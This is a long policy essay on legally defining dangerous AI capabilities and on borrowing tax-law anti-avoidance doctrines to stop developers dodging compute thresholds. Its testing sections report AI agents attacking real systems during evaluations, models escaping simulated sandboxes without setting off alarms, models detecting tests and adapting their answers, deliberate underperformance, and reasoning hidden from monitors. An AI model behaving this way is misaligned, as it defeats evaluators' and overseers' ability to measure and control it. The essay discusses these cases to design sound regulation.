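A criterion based only on what a model "exhibits" gives the developer an incentive to test carelessly. The developer can ask a few questions, get bad answers, and record that the model lacks the capability. Elicitation means finding out how much better the model can do with better instructions, worked examples, software that lets it act, or fine-tuning. A criterion based on what the model "could be modified" to do makes elicitation part of the legal test.

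That wording needs a limit, or it would cover a harmless chatbot because someone could spend $50 million turning it into something else. The order's limit was the word "easily", but an engineer at a leading lab and a judge would read it very differently.

A sum of money would be a clearer limit. The law could cover whatever a skilled team can get the model to do by spending up to, say, $100,000 on modifying and running it. A single budget also lets the testers divide the money among fine-tuning, running time and attempts as an attacker would. As computing gets cheaper, the same sum will pay for more modification and running time, so the definition will cover more models. That is reasonable here because attackers pay the lower prices too.

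If the developer plans to publish the weights, the testers should fine-tune the model, because users will. If the developer keeps the weights private, it may argue that nobody outside can fine-tune the model and that prompting alone is a fair test. I would accept that argument only for duties that concern users, because someone could steal the weights and the developer's own staff already have them.

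### With tools, and with the safeguards off

A model that can only write text may fail at a task it completes easily with a web browser and the ability to run programs. Since users will supply these tools, a test without them can understate what the model can do. But realistic tools can also make the test dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, gave AI agents internet access in a cyber evaluation to match what an attacker would have. In a few runs, the agents used it against real systems and people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran.

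Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A statute should therefore require "tools equivalent to those available to users, in a contained environment", and leave it to the testers to imitate the internet convincingly.

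The same Anthropic post describes it as standard to run cyber evaluations without the safeguards that come with released models, so the order's rule on safeguards matches what testers already do. But switching off a filter doesn't remove a model's trained tendency to refuse. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that restrict what a program can reach. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs even with safeguards off. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts it did make succeeded without setting off an alarm.

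If the refusals were spread evenly, the model succeeded in about 16% of all runs in that sandbox (45% of the remaining 36%). Under a law that counted refusals as failures, its score would be 16%. AISI left the refusals out, which is better, though 45% may also be wrong if the model tended to refuse in the runs where it would have done best or worst. Testing a copy the developer has trained not to refuse would largely avoid the problem.

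This test gives developers no credit for making a safe product, and they can fairly object to that. They should get the credit at a later stage, because the definition decides whether a developer has duties, and good safeguards are one way to carry them out. A developer who removes the dangerous knowledge itself, so that $100,000 of work won't bring it back, rightly falls outside the definition.

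### Who runs the tests

The developer knows the model best and can test it during training, but it also has the most to gain from a low score and can get one by chance if it repeats the test. Suppose the legal threshold is 50% on a set of 100 tasks, and a model's true success rate is 55%. If its results vary independently from task to task, it will score below 50% in about 13% of runs. A developer that runs the test five times and reports only the lowest score has about an even chance of staying under the threshold. The law should require the developer to report every run and combine the results.

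*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum (an industry group of large AI developers), recommends separating the people who assess a model from the people who build it. This helps a little, but both groups still work for the same company.

Outside testers are more independent but see only what the developer lets them see, and can publish even less. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern about publication, but it doesn't justify withholding the evidence from a regulator that can keep it confidential. Anthropic's later *Measurements for understanding the pace of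 AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to widen access by placing evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to its internal risk teams'.

Few regulators have the staff or equipment to run every test themselves. It is more practical for the developer to run the full set and for an outside tester, chosen by the regulator, to repeat a sample and add some tasks that the developer hasn't seen. The added tasks make the results harder to manipulate, because a developer could train a model to fail published tasks much more easily than tasks it doesn't know.

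### A fixed level, or a comparison with other models

An absolute criterion sets a level of performance, such as guiding a novice through a particular laboratory procedure. A relative criterion, such as the EU's "high-impact capabilities", compares the model with the most advanced ones. The choice between them depends mainly on whether a danger decreases as better models appear, but they also differ in how easily a developer can apply or manipulate them.

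If a relative criterion counts unreleased models among "the most advanced models", a developer can't always apply it, because its rivals' best models may be secret. If the criterion counts only released models, a company can influence the comparison by deciding when to release its own.

Comparing a new model with an earlier one is more useful for identifying models that need no further testing than for identifying dangerous ones. According to the Frontier Model Forum's report, developers often test whether a new model scores consistently lower, for example on biology questions, than an earlier model that they judged safe to release. This test is inexpensive and could spare most small developers more elaborate testing. The comparison has to cover each dangerous field separately, since a model that is worse in general may be better at virology. According to the report, a new kind of ability,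 such as operating a computer, may also need its own assessment even when the model's ordinary scores are low.

*A Proposal to Identify High Impact Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* deals with how to recognise the EU's relative category from capabilities, whereas Article 51 only presumes it from compute. The study is in the same collection from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre as the one by Erben and colleagues. The collection's editors describe the proposals as uncertain and stress that they are not the Commission's position.

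A third study would categorise modified models as new models "based on behavioural changes", in the words of its title. Unlike the Commission's one-third rule, this test would cover a company that used a little fine-tuning to make a model much better at cyberattacks, and exempt one that used half the original compute to teach a model Icelandic. But all fine-tuning changes behaviour somehow, even if only the model's tone, so a statute should count only changes in the listed capabilities that are larger than the normal variation between runs.

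### Benchmarks and combined indices

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* suggests that a statute can describe a capability in general terms and that specific measures fit better in regulations. The simplest measure to name is a benchmark. The Frontier Model Forum's report mentions several, including LAB-Bench for practical biology research and SWE-bench for repairing real software. But naming one in a statute would let every developer know which questions a model has to get wrong to fall outside the definition, and the legislature would have to amend the law when the benchmark became too easy.

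An index combines many benchmarks into one score. The best-known method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Ho and others published in December 2025. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, it uses item response theory, which examiners also use to compare pupils who sat different papers. In the usual form of the theory,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. With a = 1, a model two units above it should score 88%. Fitting the formula to many models and benchmarks at once puts them all on one scale, even if no model has taken every test.

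This makes an index harder to manipulate than a single benchmark, because a developer would have to lower the model's scores on many tests at once. But the method can estimate a score from any subset of tests, so the regulator should choose the subset. Otherwise, a developer could leave out the tests on which the model does surprisingly well. An index is an average, so a model that is excellent at virology and mediocre at everything else gets a mediocre score. An index therefore suits the EU's general category much better than a rule about weapons.

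### Pretraining loss

To calculate pretraining loss, a tester runs the model on text that was not in its training data. For each token, the tester takes the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. The loss is the average of these values. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.69 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 50%.

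Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that progress in this kind of prediction is key to understanding the advance of AI. Perplexity is another way to express loss. Loss responds to better algorithms and, unlike an exam score, has no ceiling that models soon reach. But oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's reply, gives figures that show what loss leaves out. The index in the table is Anthropic's version of the combined score.

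| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A law covering every model with a loss below 0.89 would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed o3, the more capable model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

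It has since changed quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) used OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all measured on the same unseen code, and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. If a legislature set a threshold 0.1 below the best model's loss, models would reach it in about four and a half years at the old rate and in less than eight months at the new one. However, OpenAI's sample of unseen code is small, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the curve's shape is partly an artefact.

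Loss is easy to manipulate, too. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model gives Z a probability of zero, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so a single Z in the test text makes its average loss infinite, even if it is very capable at everything that doesn't need a Z. An auditor would easily spot this, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler versions, and some cases where nobody can say whether a design choice counts as manipulation. They still think a limit on loss would do more good than harm.

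Loss figures may not be comparable even when developers report them honestly. Davidmanheim (2026) observes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,200. If one splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.75. A legal limit should therefore use loss per character, measured on the same texts for every developer. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could produce a shared set of texts fairly easily.

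Kaplan proposes using several measures together. According to oaoage, these would cover a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, and Anthropic would share data with OpenAI and others. Kaplan also worries that a limit on loss alone would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to improve a model. These proposals are for pacing development. A legal definition needs something narrower, but the objection to using a single number applies to both.

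### Task length

METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. It first times people with the right skills on each task, then estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A legislator can understand "software work that takes an expert a day" far more easily than an index score of 149.

This test would require a lot of skilled labour. Having three people attempt each of fifty 40-hour tasks would take 6,000 hours. Kinniment and colleagues found that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve, so a threshold set at the length of the longest tasks would depend on the weakest data. Success half the time may also be the wrong standard. It is enough for an attacker who can try again, but it is little evidence that a system can do a job in which one mistake ruins everything. A result for software tasks also can't be carried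 over to biology.

### Tests that top out

A test stops distinguishing between the best models when they get nearly everything right. In the formula for the index, with a = 1, a model five units above a benchmark's difficulty should score 99.3%, and a model six units above it should score 99.8%. A few incorrectly marked questions would hide that difference.

A low score on an easy test is good evidence that a model can't do something harder, provided that the model was trying, but a nearly perfect score leaves open whether it can. If a model has got full marks on every existing test, its developer shouldn't be able to argue that it lacks a capability because none of those tests shows that it has it.

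### Models that recognise tests

A model may also notice that it is being tested. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI has acknowledged its newer models can often do this. Unrealistic data or tool responses can reveal a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

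That figure does not by itself show that the model underperforms on capability tests. A model may consider that it is being tested without believing it, and a model that does believe it may still do its best. The incentive could also differ, since a model that wanted to look good in an alignment evaluation would behave better than usual, but to hide a capability it would have to do worse.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, separates noticing a test from behaving differently because of it. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal workings during automated audits of its behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts it found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, against 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic's published account barely estimates how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. A regulator would need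 exactly that estimate.

Reading the model's written reasoning won't settle the question either. 凤凰网 reports that AISI found GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any steps, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. A model that can do this could presumably also decide to fail a test without writing that down. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's article, concludes that several of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

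A better check is to briefly train a copy of the model on similar tasks with correct answers. Larsen and colleagues suggest this kind of training to bring out abilities that a company has deliberately hidden, and it might also work on a model that is hiding them itself. If a little training raises the score very sharply, the model probably had the ability already. A legal test that allows for modification requires this check anyway.

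### A clause

A statute or regulation could combine these choices as follows. The amounts in square brackets are only illustrations.

1. A model has a covered capability if a skilled team could make it perform a listed task at the listed level by spending no more than [$100,000] on modifying and running it, with tools equivalent to those available to users.
2. Testers must work in a contained environment, switch off the safeguards and not count a refusal as a failure.
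3. The developer must report every run. It must give a tester chosen by the agency the same access as its own staff, and the tester must include tasks that the developer has not seen.
4. A developer who claims that a model lacks a covered capability must prove it.
5. A result is inconclusive if its margin of error includes the listed level, if the only tests on which the model did badly are harder than the listed task, or if the testers omitted a check for deliberate underperformance that the agency requires.
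6. While the result is inconclusive, the developer must secure the model, report incidents and continue testing as if the model had the capability. The agency may not prohibit the model's release on this ground alone.

The fifth paragraph refers to checks that the agency requires, because nobody can completely rule out deliberate underperformance. If the law demanded certainty, every result would be inconclusive.

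The last three paragraphs also give the developer a reason to test more, whereas an ordinary capability trigger rewards testing less. Suppose that the listed level is 50% and a model completes 41 of 100 tasks. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 51%, so the result is inconclusive and the duties apply. If the developer tests the model on 400 tasks and it again completes 41%, the interval narrows to about 36% to 46%. The developer has then shown that the model is below the listed level, and the duties no longer apply.

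The clause should apply only above a low threshold of compute or company size, because the burden of proof would be too heavy for some developers. A student with a home-made spam filter, for example, can't spend $100,000 proving that it doesn't build weapons. A developer above the threshold should be able to meet the burden cheaply by showing that its model does worse, in each listed field, than one the agency has already cleared.

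## An anti-avoidance clause: what tax law offers and where it falls short

A developer may find an arrangement that fits the wording of a law's criteria but defeats their purpose, however carefully the legislature drafted them. Tax authorities have faced this problem for about a century, and courts and legislatures have given them several ways to disregard an arrangement because of its purpose or substance, even if every step was lawful. An anti-avoidance clause would allow the same in an AI law.

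To see how the tax doctrines would apply to AI, suppose a company trains two models, a planner and a programmer, with 9 × 10^25 FLOP each. It releases them in March as separate products. In May it issues an update that connects them, and together they can break into corporate networks, which neither could do alone. Training them took 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP in total, but California's law applies its threshold of 10^26 to each model. If none of the company's other models exceeds the threshold, the company has no duties under that law.

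The evidence might show that the company planned from the start to connect the models. Before training, it told staff in a memo to keep both runs below 10^26 and to connect the models two months after release. Its engineers trained both models to exchange messages in a private format, then turned that feature off until May. Or the evidence might show that the connection was unplanned. The company built the models for different customers, both sold well, and a customer suggested connecting them in April.

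### Gregory v. Helvering

In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held 1,000 shares in another firm. If the company had given her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead, she set up a new company on 18 September and had the old one transfer the shares to it three days later. On 24 September she dissolved the new company, received the shares, and immediately sold them for $133,333.33. The transfer met the tax code's definition of a corporate "reorganization", and shares distributed in a reorganization received favourable tax treatment.

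Justice Sutherland, writing for the US Supreme Court in 1935, accepted that people may lawfully arrange their affairs to pay less tax. If Gregory had really reorganised a business, her wish to save tax would not have mattered. But the new company never did any business, so the transfer was not "the thing which the statute intended". Gregory owed tax as if the old company had paid her a dividend.

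A court that applied this test to the AI company would ask whether the two separate models were real. Gregory's company existed for six days and did nothing, whereas customers would have used the model for two months, so the court would probably not treat the two models as one, even in the planned version. The memo would hardly help, because the Court deliberately set motive aside.

### The step transaction doctrine

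American courts can also merge the steps of a plan and tax the result as if the taxpayer had reached it directly. Judge Brorby (1999), in *True v. United States*, describes three tests for when courts can do this, and a plan need only meet one of them.

| Test | What the court asks | Evidence that would link the two models |
|---|---|---|
| End result | Did the taxpayer intend from the start to reach this result through these steps? | The memo |
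| Interdependence | Would one step have been pointless without the others? | Few customers for either model alone |
| Binding commitment | Had the taxpayer already promised to take the later steps when it took the first? | A contract, signed before training, to deliver the connected product |

Courts seldom use the third test, and mostly when years have passed between the steps.

The case involved a Wyoming family, the Trues, with ranching and oil businesses. They wanted to buy five ranches, but an owner can gradually deduct the cost of an oil lease from taxable income and can't do the same for land. One of the family's oil companies therefore bought the land and traded it to a second oil company for leases that were already producing. The land then passed through the family members to the ranching business. The Trues admitted that they had meant it to end up there from the beginning, and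 neither oil company had any use for a ranch, so the court merged the steps.

The family had also passed oil leases through two brokerage companies, but the government's evidence there was weaker. When the brokers bought a lease, nobody yet knew which company would receive it, and buying and reselling leases was the brokers' normal business. The court sent that dispute back for trial.

The planned version of the AI case resembles the ranches, and the unplanned version resembles the leases. The interdependence test would also protect the unplanned version, because each model sold well alone. In *William R. Klauer et al. v. Commissioner*, Judge Chiechi similarly declined to merge the sales of three parcels of land because the buyer could have taken any one of them without the others. The time between the steps also matters. According to an article by the law firm Wood LLP, courts have often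 found that negotiating a later step was not enough by itself to merge it with an earlier one. A few emails about connecting the models someday would therefore be much weaker evidence than the memo.

The Trues had a genuine business reason for taking an indirect route: they wanted the parents to pay a larger share of the price. The court believed them but still merged the steps. That is encouraging for legal definitions of AI, because a developer can nearly always give an engineering reason for a design.

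But merging the steps would not bring the two models under California's law. The doctrine lets a court ignore needless intermediate steps. Once the court ignored the oil companies, it was left with a ranching business that had bought land. If a court ignored the two months between release and connection, it would be left with a company that had trained two models and supplied them together. Each model would still have taken 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and the law would still count them separately. An AI clause therefore has to say that the two count as one model trained with their combined compute.

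### Ramsay and the purpose of the words

W.T. Ramsay Ltd, a British farming company with a taxable gain, bought a ready-made scheme to produce a matching loss. It bought shares in another company, made that company two equal loans, and then moved the interest from the first to the second. It sold the second loan at a supposedly tax-free gain and lost about the same amount on the shares. In 1981 the House of Lords looked at the scheme as a whole and found no real loss.

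British courts have since treated the *Ramsay* approach as a way of reading statutes. A judge works out the purpose of the provision and applies it to a realistic view of the facts. The First-tier Tribunal did this in *Kevin John Pitt v The Commissioners for HMRC*, where the taxpayer claimed a loss on some securities. It held that, viewed realistically, no loss had arisen and the taxpayer had never acquired the securities.

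A judge using this approach might decide that two networks trained to exchange private messages are realistically one model. That is possible in the planned version, but it would stretch the word "model" far, and American judges usually stay closer to a statute's text. The approach also needs a purpose, and California's definition of a frontier model doesn't mention danger. A legislature that wants judges to read its definition in light of its purpose should state that purpose beside it.

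### The economic substance rule

In 2010 Congress put a doctrine that grew out of Gregory's case into section 7701(o) of the tax code. The test, as quoted by Preng, Webber and Vasquez (2026) in *Economic Substance Has Drawn Renewed IRS Attention*, applies when the doctrine is "relevant" to a transaction. The transaction then has economic substance only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it. Effects on federal income tax don't count towards either part. This rule is harder to avoid because the taxpayer has to satisfy both parts, whereas a definition that requires every listed feature is easy to avoid by dropping one.

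The most important recent case is the Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026). Liberty Global, a telecommunications company, found a mismatch between two provisions of the 2017 tax reform. Its advisers designed a four-step plan, Project Soy, which reached its sixteenth version before the company carried it out over four days in December 2018. The first three steps created $4.8 billion of earnings on paper. The fourth was a real sale of a Belgian business, and the company used the paper earnings to avoid tax on the $2.4 billion gain from the sale.

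Liberty Global conceded that the first three steps of its plan had no economic substance. It argued that the doctrine was not relevant because the plan complied with the tax code and consisted of ordinary business transactions, such as setting up companies. The court judged the plan as a whole and rejected both arguments. It reasoned that advisers would otherwise protect any scheme by including a few ordinary steps.

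The AI company would pass the economic substance test in both versions. Training two models costs a great deal and produces two products that people pay for, so it changes the company's position, and the company can say that smaller models are cheaper to train and run. The test catches transactions that have no real effect apart from tax, and a trained model always has other effects. But in the planned version, the company also turned off a finished feature for two months, which earned it nothing. The trial court in Liberty Global's case disregarded only the three steps that had no real effect apart from tax, and it taxed the real sale. An AI clause could likewise focus on the step that makes no sense without the law.

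A drafter should not copy the word "relevant". Congress left it undefined and told courts to decide relevance "as if this subsection had never been enacted". The US Tax Court first examined the question in November 2025, in *Patel*. According to Tax Controversy 360's *Tax Court confirms codified economic substance doctrine requires threshold relevancy determination* (2025), the court held that relevance is a separate question from the two-part test. Five months later, the Tenth Circuit called that issue a red herring in Liberty Global's case and found the doctrine relevant because the company had sought a benefit that Congress did not intend. An AI agency would not have the decades of earlier cases that tax judges could consult.

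### The British general anti-abuse rule

Britain added a general anti-abuse rule (GAAR) to its tax law in the *Finance Act 2013*. The rule applies to an abusive arrangement if obtaining a tax advantage was "the main purpose, or one of the main purposes". An arrangement is abusive if it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". A court considers, among other things, whether the arrangement's results fit the policy of the tax provisions, whether it includes contrived or abnormal steps, and whether it is meant to exploit a shortcoming in the law.

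Lawyers call the test for abuse "double reasonableness". The judge must decide whether anyone could reasonably think the arrangement was reasonable, not whether it actually was. *General anti-abuse rule (GAAR) guidance* (2020), from the British tax authority HMRC, describes the purpose test as a low threshold and the abuse test as a much higher one. For instance, the rule doesn't cover putting savings into a tax-free account, although people do it to save tax. It also doesn't cover awkward steps that a taxpayer takes only to avoid being taxed on more than the real gain. HMRC must get the opinion of an independent advisory panel before it can finally apply the rule, and a court must take that opinion into account.

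In the planned version, the memo shows that avoiding the law was a main purpose. Dividing work between specialised models is ordinary engineering, so a panel of engineers could reasonably accept that part, but they would find the two-month delay much harder to defend. The agency would probably win in the planned version and lose in the unplanned one, which is the right result in both. The remedy would also suit AI, because British officials may make any "just and reasonable" adjustments, which could include adding the two compute figures together.

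### Canada and the European Union

Canada's general anti-avoidance rule, section 245 of its Income Tax Act, once covered a transaction only if its primary purpose was to obtain a tax benefit. In June 2024, Parliament lowered this to one of the main purposes. The transaction must also misuse or abuse the tax provisions. Since the amendments, a significant lack of economic substance tends to indicate abuse but doesn't prove it. It would be sensible for an AI clause to treat economic substance the same way, since a developer wouldn't escape the clause just because its models were real products.

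The EU's doctrine comes from a 2006 judgment of the European Court of Justice about Halifax, a British bank. Halifax wanted to build call centres but could recover less than 5% of the VAT on the construction, so it routed the work through subsidiaries to recover all of it. The Court held that such an arrangement is abusive if it produces a tax advantage contrary to the purpose of the rules and objective factors show that its essential aim is to obtain that advantage. The doctrine doesn't apply if the activity may have some explanation other than the tax advantage. A developer could almost always offer another explanation for its design, so an AI clause with an "essential aim" test would be very weak. Even in the planned version, the company could say that it divided the models to save compute.

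### Structuring cash to avoid a report

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Since 1986 it has been a crime to divide a transaction into smaller amounts to evade the report. This offence is a closer model for a rule against avoiding an AI threshold than the tax doctrines are, because it protects a duty to provide information and applies whether or not any tax is saved.

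Waldemar Ratzlaf brought $100,000 in cash to a Reno casino to pay part of a $160,000 debt. When the casino told him it would have to report the payment, he went to different banks and bought cheques for less than $10,000 each. At the time, the statute punished only people who broke it "willfully". In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the prosecution had to prove Ratzlaf knew that structuring, or splitting transactions to avoid a report, was illegal. It noted that people may have innocent reasons for avoiding a report, such as a fear of burglars learning about their cash.

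Congress removed the requirement of wilfulness later that year. A prosecutor must still prove that the defendant knew about the reporting duty and meant to evade it, but need not prove that the defendant knew structuring was a crime. The tax authority used the wider offence to seize the bank accounts of small businesses that had earned their money lawfully and kept their deposits under $10,000. Congress restricted such seizures in 2019.

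A similar offence for AI would cover the planned version, since the memo shows knowledge and purpose. Without a memo, prosecutors could infer a cash structurer's purpose from the pattern of deposits, because a person who makes nine deposits of $9,000 rarely gains anything else by dividing the money. A pattern of training runs just below a threshold would be much weaker evidence, because a developer may gain a lot from training two smaller models.

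### Who must prove the case, and what happens next

These doctrines also differ in how a dispute works.

| Doctrine | Who must prove the main point | Remedy | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gregory* and step transaction | Usually the taxpayer | Tax the result as if the taxpayer had reached it directly | None in the doctrine itself |
| *Ramsay* | Usually the taxpayer, on appeal against an assessment | Apply the provision to the scheme as a whole | None in the doctrine itself |
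| Section 7701(o) | Usually the taxpayer | Refuse the tax benefit | 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer did not disclose the transaction |
| British GAAR | The tax authority | Just and reasonable adjustments | 60% of the tax advantage |
| Canada's section 245 | The taxpayer on purpose, the government on abuse | Refuse the benefit, so far as is reasonable | 25% of the benefit, unless the taxpayer disclosed the transaction |
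| *Halifax* | Depends on national rules of evidence | Restore the position without the abuse | None without a clear legal basis |
| Structuring | The prosecution, beyond reasonable doubt | Forfeiture of the money | Up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases |

Parliament added the British penalty to the *Finance Act 2013* later. Placing the burden of proof on HMRC may matter less than it seems. According to a Tax Journal article (2012) on the draft rule, the burden would probably decide only evenly balanced cases.

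As Preng and colleagues explain, a taxpayer generally can't avoid the American penalty by showing good faith, and in *Patel* the Tax Court held that disclosure reduces it only if the taxpayer discloses the transaction when filing the return. An AI law could adapt this rule by reducing or waiving the penalty for a developer that describes its plan to the agency before training. The agency would also learn about the plan when that information is most useful.

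Even a 60% penalty may not deter a confident company. Suppose a scheme saves $10 million in tax, and that a company whose scheme fails must pay the tax and the penalty, $16 million in all. If the chance of this is p, the scheme costs 16p on average, so it is worth trying unless p exceeds 10/16, or 62.5%. For the American penalties of 40% and 20%, the figures are about 71% and 83%. (Legal fees, interest and bad publicity would lower all three.)

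### Standards against ever finer rules

Anti-avoidance clauses are standards, like an order to drive safely, rather than rules, like a speed limit. The economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so rules are worth writing for situations that come up often.

David Weisbach, a tax scholar at the University of Chicago, argues in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) that any set of rules will produce wrong results in some rare situations. A legislature can normally ignore these because correcting them isn't worth the effort. But taxpayers look for the situations in which the rules are wrong in their favour, so the rare situations become common. The legislature then has to write another rule, which has mistakes of its own. If a standard stops taxpayers from exploiting the mistakes, the original rules can stay simple.

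Project Soy supports Weisbach's argument. The US Treasury tried to close the mismatch with a finer rule, a 2019 regulation that applied retroactively from the start of 2018. The trial court held it invalid because the Treasury had skipped the required public consultation. The government then won with the economic substance doctrine. Officials who depend on rules have to find each gap and close it by the correct procedure, often after someone has used it.

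Critics of these standards mostly object that people can't tell what the law is. The Senate Finance Committee's *Economic Substance Doctrine* paper notes that detailed tax rules let both taxpayers and the government calculate income with reasonable accuracy and predictability, and a doctrine that can override those rules removes some of that accuracy and predictability. The law firm Davis Polk complains that the Tenth Circuit's decision gives no meaningful guidance on when the doctrine applies. The full court declined to rehear the case in August 2026, but three judges would have reheard it. One of them, Eid (2026), wrote in *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* that the majority's test "gives too much deference to courts and the government".

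Others think the majority was right. Federal Tax Procedure Blog's *Liberty Global's Tax Scam Fails in Tenth Circuit* (2026) calls the company's steps farcical and argues that the doctrine in the code is the old judicial one with a few added details. Liberty Global also seems to have had warning, since it had watched for a regulation that would defeat its plan, and its executives knew one could apply retroactively.

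I think officials' discretion is a more serious problem. Preng and colleagues describe how the American tax authority used the economic substance rule sparingly for years, then began applying it aggressively in 2022, although the statute had not changed. In a pending case, *Harty*, the authority is seeking the 40% penalty from taxpayers who used the tax code's default method for reporting instalment sales. Bloomberg Tax's *Liberty Global Seen Boosting IRS on Economic Substance Doctrine* (2026) quotes a lawyer for a taxpayers' group who expects the authority to become more aggressive.

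Britain had the same argument before it adopted its rule. The group that proposed the rule wanted it to cover only highly artificial schemes. *The GAAR* (2012), by the law firm Macfarlanes, objected that the final version depended on reasonableness instead of artificiality, and so brought uncertainty into normal tax planning. A drafter of an AI clause can answer this objection by requiring an artificial step as well as an improper purpose.

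Several overlapping standards are worse than one. Sancilio (2016), a law review note, finds that the economic substance rule and the step transaction tests give inconsistent results, and proposes applying the first and keeping the second as a backstop. The tests also conflict in the planned version of the AI case, where the end result test links the two models and the economic substance test does not. A statute requiring an AI agency to "apply the principles of tax law" would therefore give it almost no guidance.

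Kaplow's argument partly supports using a standard for frontier AI. There are few developers and few very large training runs, so a detailed rule for each possible arrangement would rarely be used. But each run costs a lot, and a developer needs to know how the standard applies before spending the money. A standard is therefore reasonable only if the developer can get a prompt ruling.

### Why AI is harder than tax

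An anti-avoidance clause in tax law does not count paying less tax as a business reason, but using less compute is a very good business reason. A developer that trains a model below 10^26 FLOP saves money on chips and electricity, finishes sooner and may end up with a model that is cheaper to run. An anti-avoidance clause would therefore not cover the Anthropic models that fell below that figure, nor should it. If the legislature wants to cover them, it has to change the threshold.

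There is also no tax benefit to measure. A tax official can calculate what the Trues would have owed on a direct purchase and bill them for it, but nobody can say what the AI company would have built without the law. It might have trained one model with 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, or one with 1.2 × 10^26, or the same two. A penalty of 60% of the advantage would have no clear meaning either. If the advantage were the money saved by not writing a safety plan or filing reports, the penalty would be trivial for a company with a popular model.

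Tax paid late with interest leaves the treasury roughly where it should have been, but a developer that should have tested its models before releasing them can't do so afterwards. If the agency needs three years to win its case against the planner and the programmer, the company will probably have replaced both by then. An AI clause therefore has to take effect quickly, which makes it more important to keep it narrow.

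A tax authority always wants the tax, but an AI regulator should welcome it when a developer escapes the law by removing a dangerous capability. An anti-avoidance clause for AI must therefore test whether the capability remains as well as why the company acted.

### Fair notice and legal certainty

The US Constitution requires a law to give people fair notice of what it forbids and to give officials enough guidance to prevent arbitrary enforcement. Courts apply this vagueness doctrine most strictly to criminal laws and to laws that restrict speech. They are more tolerant of economic regulation. (A developer that publishes its model's weights may well argue that publishing them is speech.)

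Two Supreme Court cases show roughly how vague a law can be. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Court upheld a local law that required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. It noted that a business can ask officials to clarify a rule, and that a law is less likely to be unfairly vague if it applies only to people who know what they are doing. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Court struck down a provision that lengthened prison sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes posing a "serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and estimate its risk, instead of looking at what the defendant had done.

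A clause that penalised "any attempt to evade the spirit of this Act" would be at serious risk of failing under these cases. A clause has a much better chance if it applies to the developer's actual conduct, requires proof of purpose and lets the developer ask in advance. It is safer still if it initially just applies the ordinary duties, and penalises only developers that knew they were covered or hid the facts.

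EU law leads to a similar design. In *Halifax* the Court of Justice said that rules must be certain and their application foreseeable, especially when they have financial consequences. A taxpayer who abused the rules had to repay the VAT, but a penalty would have needed "a clear and unambiguous legal basis". A European legislature that wants to fine developers for avoidance must therefore write the fine into the law rather than rely on judges to derive it from the general doctrine.

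### A narrow clause

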